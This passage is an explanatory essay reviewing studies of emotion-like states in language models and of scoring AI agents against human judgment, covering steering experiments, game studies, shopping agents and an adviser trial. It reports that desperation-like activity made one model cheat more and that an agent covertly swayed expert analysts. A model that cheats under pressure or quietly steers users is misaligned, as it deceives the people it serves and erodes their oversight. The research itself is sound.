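Results from smaller models are much less tidy. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 models with up to about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and an auction. The researchers measured how far each answer moved as a percentage of the range of possible answers. They also measured the net movement in the direction that earlier experiments had led them to expect in people, and repeated the test with random vectors. These are the averages for three of the models when they answered without writing out their reasoning:

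| Model | Shift with emotion vectors | Shift with random vectors | Net shift in the human direction with emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 22.7% | 23.8% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 20.3% | 21.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 22.8% | 23.1% | 0.1% |

Random vectors changed the answers as much as emotion vectors did, so most of the change was probably disruption. The small shift in the human direction is better evidence of an emotional effect, since random vectors produced almost no such shift, but some models didn't show it. The steering may also have failed to produce the intended states. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5 models towards fear, one layer at a time, and asked them to name their emotion, "fear" became the most likely answer in at most 7 of 88 layers.

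Lin and colleagues found that most of the models' answers shifted more when the models reasoned in writing first. The researchers suggest that reasoning gives an emotional bias more chances to build up. But the random vectors also had more effect with written reasoning, so the larger shifts may have little to do with emotion.

Other small studies are also hard to interpret. In a pilot test with only four prompts in *Under Pressure* (2026), a "pressure" vector made a 2-billion-parameter model more likely to take a shortcut and a "calm" vector made it less likely, but both effects reversed in a smaller model. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), researchers steered a model that interprets images. Fear and anger both moved its judgments towards "dangerous", and happiness moved them towards "safe". Lerner and Keltner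 would expect anger to make the world look safer. But the steering also changed which emotion the model saw in photographs of faces, which could explain the anger result, since an angry face looks more dangerous than a happy one.

### Upsetting stories and card games

Other researchers try to induce moods in models with text instead of changing their activations. In *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*, three models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) shopped for groceries on budgets of $27, $54 and $108, before and after they were given traumatic stories. Across 2,250 runs, the stories consistently made the baskets less healthy, by 0.081 to 0.126 points on the researchers' health score.

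The effect sizes, between 1.07 and 2.05 standard deviations, would be very large in psychology. But runs of the same model tend to vary less than different people do, so even a modest change can produce a large effect size. Comparing shopping before and after a story also can't separate the effect of its traumatic content from that of any long, irrelevant text.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no such consistent effect in the Iowa gambling task, where players must learn to avoid two bad decks of cards. The researchers tested four small open models: GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each model first wrote a short scene meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, then played with the scene still in the conversation. They built three kinds of agent from each model.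 One kind received only a record of past rounds, another also reasoned briefly before each choice, and the third kept notes on its strategy.

On average, the emotions made no significant difference to how well the agents played, whereas a 2008 study of people found that happy players improved faster at first. Anger did affect some agents. With the simplest design, it made Qwen2.5 settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier but GPT-oss-20b settle later. Among GPT-oss-20b agents that kept notes, those that started badly were slower to recover after the anger scene.

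Ho and colleagues ran each combination only 18 times. A comparison of two groups of 18 will often miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so the experiment can't rule out moderate effects. The researchers checked that the models could rate the scenes as pleasant or unpleasant, but a model can recognise anger in a passage without entering an angry state.

### Paying to punish

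Emotion seemed to matter more in a game about fairness. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 1,159 people and 4,068 AI agents watch one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. The agents were 1,017 each from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each participant had 10 points and could spend a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. The divider had not wronged the participant, and punishing brought no material benefit. In the main experiment, participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before and after deciding.

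People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people did. Their rate of punishment jumped as soon as the division was 16 to 14, then stayed high. Cost generally affected their choices less, though GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

Liu and colleagues then used a machine-learning program to estimate how much each factor helped to predict the decisions. In people, the unfairness of the division accounted for 34% of the total, cost for 31% and the pleasantness rating for 21%. In o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained to reason before answering, the pleasantness rating was the most important factor, at 43% and 41%.

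These figures don't show that an emotion drove the decisions. A model that followed the rule "unequal divisions are bad and deserve punishment" would give low ratings and punish, and its ratings would predict its decisions very well. The models also had no use for the points, though the people had little at stake either, because each point was worth a hundredth of a yuan.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers stopped asking for emotion ratings, and both people and models then punished less often. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models' emotions guided their decisions and that patterns learned from training text could not explain the result. The experiment does not establish this, because once a model has written that it feels terrible, punishing the divider is a natural way to continue the text, with or without an emotional state. The researchers also compared emotion ratings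 with a mathematics exercise that used the same kind of grid, but only in people.

### Happiness across GPT versions

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, the researchers asked players to rate their happiness from 0 to 100.

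Estimated loss aversion fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1, which means GPT-4.1 gave losses less weight than gains. The exact figure for GPT-4.1 is doubtful because the researchers limited estimates to between 0.5 and 5, and its average was close to the minimum. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, and about as often as a player who always chose the option with the higher average payoff.

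To describe the happiness ratings, the researchers used a formula developed for people:

happiness = baseline + sum over rounds of γ^(rounds ago) × (a × certain reward + b × expected value of gamble + c × surprise).

Surprise is the result of a gamble minus its expected value, and γ measures how long events keep affecting the ratings. If γ is 0.5, a win four rounds ago counts about 6% as much as a win now. If γ is 0.9, it counts about 66% as much. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had higher values of γ than people, so past results affected their ratings for longer. All four models also had a higher baseline than people.

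The models' ratings rose and fell somewhat like human happiness, but the experiment didn't test whether happiness changed their next choice. Their high baseline may only reflect a cheerful writing style. Anthropic found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an assistant made its "gloomy" and "broody" vectors more active and its "enthusiastic" vector less active. Claude and GPT are different models, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a chatbot's reported mood as a measurement of its internal state.

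### Whether the prompts work by suggestion

A model might take a traumatic story before a shopping list as a hint to fill the basket with unhealthy food, because novels and magazine articles in its training data often describe stressed people eating biscuits. Far less text describes how angry people choose between decks of cards. Such hints could therefore explain why emotion affected the shopping but not the average results of the gambling task, though the two experiments also used different models and texts.

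Ho and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping emotion words out of their scenes, but a model can still infer what kind of person the scene describes. Lin and colleagues criticise prompts that tell a model to "feel" something, because emotional cues in real life are messier and less direct. They prefer steering, which they find more consistent and easier to control. Steering also leaves the prompt's wording unchanged, but it doesn't entirely rule out suggestion. Anthropic's vectors come from stories about characters, so adding the "desperate" vector may make the model write as a desperate character would.

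An actor can play a desperate man without being desperate, and a language model may likewise portray emotions without feeling them. This is a serious objection to claims that models have feelings, but it matters less for predicting their choices. Sofroniew and colleagues think that the assistant is itself a character the model has learned to write, and that its emotional patterns come partly from human characters. If that character takes real actions, such as sending an email, they have the same consequences whether or not anyone feels anything.

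Researchers could test whether a story affects a model's choices through an emotion-like state. They could give a shopping agent the traumatic story, measure its "afraid" vector, and then remove that vector while it shops. If the basket became healthy again, the state would be part of the cause of the unhealthy choices. If not, the story must have affected them in some other way. In the punishment game, researchers could replace a model's rating of −80 with one of +20 before it decided. If it then punished less, the written number itself would be influencing the decision.

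Another problem is that the shopping, gambling and punishment experiments all used models released in 2025 or earlier. Results from older models may be a poor guide to current ones, because loss aversion changed a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. The newest leading model in any of these studies is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, but the evidence on it comes from activations and steering rather than mood-inducing stories.

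### How far the resemblance goes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the closest resemblance to human emotion. Its emotion vectors become active in situations that would provoke the corresponding emotion in a person, and they change its choices in roughly the expected direction, sometimes without any sign of the emotion in its words.

The most obvious difference is that a language model has no body, so its heart can't race and its palms can't sweat. This may matter less for choice than expected, since patients whose nerves could hardly produce such reactions still did well at the Iowa gambling task. In Anthropic's study, the nearest thing to a bodily need was a token budget. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to finish.

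The model also seems to lack a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, which can shift from the user's to the assistant's to a story character's. The researchers also trained a detector to identify a speaker's emotion even when it was hidden or the speaker was talking about something else. It worked well above chance on invented dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that if a lasting state exists, the model probably stores it in a form their method can't detect, or looks back at earlier text when needed.

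A language model can produce something similar to a mood within one conversation by drawing on earlier text. In one test, a user said that married life had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described the same anniversary party in both versions. The model's "happy" vector was much more active before the reply in the "really good" version.

The woman who quarrelled with her landlord may still be angry when she decides how to travel to the wedding, even if she has stopped thinking about him. Helping her write to the landlord could affect how a model later books her travel only if the letter, or notes about it, remained in the text the model was processing. A developer who suspected that the letter had affected the booking could test this by deleting the letter and running the request again.

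## Using human judgment as a benchmark for AI agents

Developers often want an agent's decisions to be as good as human judgment. This could mean that the agent chooses what people choose, that it contradicts itself less than people do, or that people would stand by its decisions after thinking them over. If a developer found that an angry letter had changed an agent's travel booking, they would still have to decide whether the agent had made a mistake, since an angry person might have booked differently too.

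### Three tests

A reproduction test compares the agent's choices with people's actual choices, mistakes included. The simplest score is the share that match.

A coherence test compares the agent's choices only with one another, so the tester doesn't need to know what any person would do. One possible score is the share of three-option sets in which the agent's preferences don't form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

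An endorsement test measures how well an agent's decisions fit people's reflective preferences. The agent's score is the share of its decisions that people endorse when they are calm and well informed.

Suppose a company's AI agent books rooms for 90 employees at the Anchor, the Bell or the Crown. The employees first rank the hotels from photographs at the end of a long day. Of the 90, 30 rank them Anchor, Bell, Crown, another 30 rank them Bell, Crown, Anchor, and the last 30 rank them Crown, Anchor, Bell. So 60 employees prefer the Anchor to the Bell, 60 prefer the Bell to the Crown, and 60 prefer the Crown to the Anchor. After staying in all three hotels, 72 employees rank them Bell, Anchor, Crown, and the other 18 rank them Crown, Anchor, Bell. The table shows how three agents would score across the three pairs of hotels.

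| Agent's rule | Matches the evening choices | Coherent? | Decisions employees stand by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority on each pair | 67% | No | 40% |
| Reverse alphabetical order | 44% | Yes | 40% |
| Bell, then Anchor, then Crown | 44% | Yes | 80% |

The agent that follows the majority predicts the evening choices as well as any agent could if it gave everyone the same answer, but it fails the other two tests. The agent that uses reverse alphabetical order passes only the coherence test.

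### Predicting what people choose

The best-known attempt to reproduce human judgment is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Centaur reads a transcript up to some point and estimates the probability of each possible next response. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than most of the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks.

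Critics doubted that Centaur made its predictions by deciding as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people usually manage about seven. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued that it had learned a shortcut, because it still predicted well without the task description, apparently from patterns in a person's earlier answers.

Xie and Zhu also worked on a new test. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-Psych-Agent*, point out that Centaur never has to live with its own decisions. If it would have chosen B but the person chose A, the transcript simply continues from A. An agent at work has no such transcript, and one odd choice may take it into a situation that few people ever reach. So Cao and colleagues turned 25 psychological tasks into games in which the agent's choices affect what happens next. For each game they trained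 a small neural network on human players, and used it to estimate how likely a person would be to make each of the agent's moves. The score is

S = average of log(probability that the human model gives to the agent's move),

which they rescaled so that random play gets 0 and real people get 1:

(S of agent − S of random play) / (S of people − S of random play).

GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.83 when it had no memory of earlier rounds. With the full record, it averaged 1.005, making it as humanlike as people by this measure.

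An agent can get a high human-likeness score by being more predictable than people are. Suppose people press the left button 80% of the time, and each choice is scored by the log of how often people make it. People's own average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. An agent that always presses left scores log 0.8 = −0.22, which is better. Cao and colleagues found this problem in a memory game where players say whether each item matches one they saw a few steps earlier. Most items don't match, and a player who said "no match" every time would outscore people (−0.249 against −0.458). GPT without memory answered "no match" on 96% of trials. With memory it played far better, but its human-likeness score fell.

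A measure called KL divergence avoids the problem:

D = sum over possible moves of (agent's probability) × log(agent's probability / people's probability).

In the button example, D is 0.22 for the agent that always presses left and 0 for one that presses left 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues could calculate D only for two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. Giving the models the full record lowered D from 0.200 to 0.146 for DeepSeek, and from 0.166 to 0.136 for Qwen, a change small enough to be chance. Most of the apparent gain from memory came from more predictable choices.

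Even with a better formula, the human model has to extrapolate to situations that people rarely reach. Nobody has yet put people in the situations that the agents reached.

### Shopping with people and agents

Researchers can also change one feature of a decision and compare how people and agents respond. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 language-model agents and 30 people make the same choices between pairs of products in an online shop. Some products carried a nudge, such as a line calling them best sellers. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a shopper would choose a product.

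| Shopper | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

These agents simulated shoppers badly. Cherep and colleagues also call them strongly biased, which is fair for GPT-4.1 Nano, since it almost always bought the first product it saw. The criticism is less fair when agents favor higher ratings. If two products cost about the same and a shopper knows little else about them, choosing the one with the higher rating makes sense, and the shopper might well be glad that their agent did so.

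The human averages may also hide strong individual preferences. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though every participant would be as rigid as the most rigid agent. A simulator of shoppers needs to reproduce this variation between people, and its designer can't check that from the average.

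All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures say little about what current agents would buy.

### Tests of coherence

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo budgets to divide between pairs of goods as prices changed. They checked its decisions against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the rule that patients with vmPFC damage broke more often than other people. Economists score such decisions by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. For example, a woman might spend $100 on basket X when basket Y costs $90, then spend $100 on Y after prices change and X costs $95. The two purchases suggest opposite preferences. If her budgets had been just over 5% smaller, she couldn't have afforded X the second time, and there would be no contradiction. Her score is therefore 0.95, and someone who never contradicts herself scores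 1.

GPT-3.5 scored higher than 347 people did in decisions about risk, waiting, sharing and food. But its score depended on how Chen and colleagues worded the choices, and a high score requires no judgment. For example, a shopper who always spends half her money on each of two goods, whatever they cost, gets a perfect 1.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked at a wider range of preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between pairs of possible events, then fitted a utility to each event. More capable models had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to expected utility. A single scale that nobody had designed described a large model's choices fairly well.

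GPT-4o's choices give a good reason not to treat coherence as a test of values. They implied that a life in Pakistan was worth more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States. Few people of any nationality would endorse that ranking, yet a model can obey the axioms of rational choice and still produce it. The method may exaggerate how strong these preferences are, though. A model that has to pick one option can't answer that two lives matter equally, and a slight but consistent tilt in its answers will look like a value.

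Tests of risk attitude are easily confused with tests of coherence. Cao and colleagues count the gamble with the higher average payoff as the optimal choice, so a consistently cautious agent would score lower without breaking any axiom of rational choice. Testing whether an agent's risk attitude stays the same when the options are presented differently is more informative. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), the choices of models trained to reason hardly depended on the order of the options or on whether the wording was about gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both.

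An auction can test an agent's decisions without assuming anything about its attitude to risk. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $50 to an agent. If it bids $45 and a rival bids $47, it misses an item it could have had for $47. If it bids $55 and the rival bids $52, it pays $2 more than the item is worth. A bid of $50 never does worse than any other, however cautious the bidder is. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, and the other did so once. But the second model usually bid close to its value, and the item always went to the agent that valued it most, so the mistakes did little damage.

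### Who gets the kidney

When a hospital has one kidney and two patients, neither consistency nor popularity settles who should get it. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes the results of a study in which Hadi Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State gave several leading language models this choice and compared their answers with those of people in earlier studies. The patients differed in traits such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. Some comparisons varied one trait and others several. In some comparisons, the models could also choose to flip a coin.

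The models tended to focus on a single trait, such as drinking, while people weighed several. The models also hardly ever chose the coin flip, though people were often undecided.

This second difference can have a large effect on outcomes. Suppose 52% of people would give the kidney to the younger of two patients who are otherwise much alike. If a different person decided each of 1,000 such cases, the younger patients would get about 520 kidneys. An agent that always sided with the majority would give all 1,000 to the younger patients and none to the older ones, even though most people would agree with each of its decisions.

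It is less clear that flipping a coin is the better judgment. It may be the right response to two equal claims, but Hosseini suggests that people may do it to avoid responsibility. If so, getting an agent to flip coins more often would make it behave more like people without improving its judgment.

This study is closer to a test of whether the models reproduce people's answers than of whether people endorse the models' values, so it doesn't show that people reject those values. The human participants had no particular medical training and gave their own answers without seeing the models' decisions. To test endorsement, researchers would have to show people both patients, the model's choice and the best argument against it, and see whether they still agreed with the choice a week later. The participants should include patients and transplant doctors.

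Even a careful endorsement test can miss a bad result if people have nothing to compare it with. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's staff, with no human help once trading began. Some agents ran on Opus, a strong model, and others on the weaker Haiku. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Haiku's users got clearly worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as Opus's users did (4.06 against 4.05). Of 28 people who had both models at different times, 11 preferred the run with Haiku. They may have cared about things other than price, but they can hardly have approved of a loss they didn't know about.

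### When people disagree

Any score that compares an agent with people depends on how much people agree with each other. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, an agent that always gives the same answer can match at most 70% of them. A score of 68% across such questions may sound mediocre, but it would be excellent because it is close to the maximum.

People also disagree with themselves. In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme had people choose between the same pairs of gambles on two occasions, and about a quarter of the answers changed. To see what this implies for a simulator, suppose a person gives her usual answer to each question with probability p. She gives the same answer twice with probability

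p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.75 when p is about 0.85. So even an agent that always gave her usual answer would be right only about 85% of the time. If a developer reported 95% on such questions, the most likely explanation would be that the agent had access to the answers.

Publishing this ceiling next to the score is better than averaging the disagreement away. In the hotel example, each of the 90 employees had a consistent ranking, and the circle appeared only when the agent combined them. Averaging can also hide a minority with good reasons for its view. If 20% of patients would refuse an operation because of how they earn their living, an agent that recommends it to everyone will agree with the other 80% but be wrong about those same patients every time.

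### When the agent influences the people

Another problem is that people increasingly make judgments with an agent's help. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this with 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data. Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either extending the service to all farms or closing it.

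*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions the analysts had to make along the way, each with two defensible answers. They chose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, whether to assess all farms or only those enrolled, and whether to give bigger producers more weight. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that answer, and the analysts didn't know about the coin.

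KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The probability that they chose a given answer was therefore 86% when the agent favored it and 14% when the agent favored the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Many analysts probably had no view beforehand, but even among those who did, 60% switched when the agent disagreed.

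The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. Its leans on the four earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, they predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. People can also fail to acknowledge influences other than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which a manipulated listing price swayed experienced estate agents as much as it swayed students. The students admitted that it had influenced them, but most of the estate agents denied it.

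The trial had only one task, with artificial data, and the agent had a hidden instruction to take sides. But an ordinary agent has leanings too. KIberblick reports that an agent without the instruction made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If ten teams used that agent and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would look like independent confirmation, even though much of it came from using the same model.

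The agent made most of the judgment calls, but it also improved the analysts' work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

Human judgments can serve as a benchmark for an AI agent only if people make them before they hear from the agent. In this trial, a coin flip determined the agent's advice. A developer who scored the agent by how often experts agreed with it would have found about 50% agreement if the experts had decided before talking to it, and 86% if they had decided afterward.

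### Whether to build in emotional responses

Because emotion contributes so much to human decisions, a designer might want an agent to respond emotionally too, especially if the agent simulates people. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, had three language models play the ultimatum game with 100 coins. Without adjustment, the models accepted nearly any offer above 20, whereas people often refuse low offers. The researchers then gave each of 1,000 agents the measured traits of a real person, such as generosity, patience and dislike of inequality. This brought the agents' responses to unfair offers much closer to people's. With all 21 traits, the gap between GPT-4o's responses and people's shrank by about two thirds. An economist who used the unadjusted models to predict how workers would react to a pay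 cut might badly underestimate their resentment.

There is also a case for giving something like emotion to AI agents that act for someone. Robert Frank's argument that a temper can protect the person who has it applies to these agents too. Anyone who knows that an agent refuses offers below 40 coins has a reason to offer 40. A second reason is that some patients with brain damage understood that a choice was bad and made it anyway. An agent that describes a danger and carries on has a similar fault, and something like alarm might stop it.

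But an agent can refuse a bad offer without resembling an angry person. Its owner can set a minimum of 40 coins and announce it, and can sometimes let the other side inspect the rule in the software, which makes the threat hard to fake. A designer can also make an agent stop and ask before it spends an unusual amount of money, without making it afraid. The simulated survival agent similarly got the benefit of hunger by shifting its priorities when its energy ran low.

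Human-like responses also have human-like drawbacks, and possibly larger ones. Desperation-like activity made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more often. If words can trigger such a response, anyone can use those words to influence an agent. In Cherep and colleagues' shop, when two products had the same price and rating, a nudge raised the chance that GPT-4o would choose a product by 62 percentage points. The nudge didn't necessarily work through emotion. But if a seller found that "only for the next hour" made an agent act as if it were panicking, the seller would put the phrase on every page.

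The argument for imitation is good when the designer wants to predict human behaviour. In other cases, an emotion is usually useful for the behaviour it produces, such as refusing, stopping or changing priorities, and a designer can build and test those behaviours directly.

### Simulators, delegates and advisers

An AI agent meant to simulate people should be tested on how well it reproduces their choices, and being coherent where people are incoherent would be a defect. The test should compare whole distributions of choices, so that it penalises an agent for being more typical than any real person. It should also let the agent's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. Human choices made before people used such agents are probably the safest data, though they will become dated.

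A delegate, which acts on someone's behalf, should pass an endorsement test based on whether that person would endorse its choices. The average person's choices are a poor substitute. Following the user's stated wishes literally is not enough either. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that a user was on a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price and almost ignored ratings, though someone on a tight budget may be least able to replace a kettle that breaks. Coherence is a useful second test for a delegate that trades with strangers, who could exploit contradictions in its choices.

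The user's endorsement also has to be recent. According to MIT IDE, Michael Schrage argues that an agent matched perfectly to what someone wanted yesterday can lock her into remaining the person she was. An agent that has learned to book trains for a woman who fears flying should occasionally ask whether she still wants it to.

An adviser is the hardest to test, because the people who judge its advice have just heard it. Agreement is a bad score, as the analysts' trial makes plain, and so is satisfaction. But the trial itself suggests a better one. A developer can randomly assign the adviser's lean on questions with two defensible answers, and measure

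influence = share who choose A when the adviser leans towards A − share who choose A when it leans towards B.

Herdağdelen and colleagues measured 72 points. On such questions, a good adviser should bring that figure close to zero, while still strongly influencing people on questions where one answer is wrong, such as a coding error. KIberblick reports two of the researchers' suggestions for reducing it. The agent could give the best argument for each option, or ask what the analyst thinks before offering a view. Nobody has shown how much either would reduce the 72 points.
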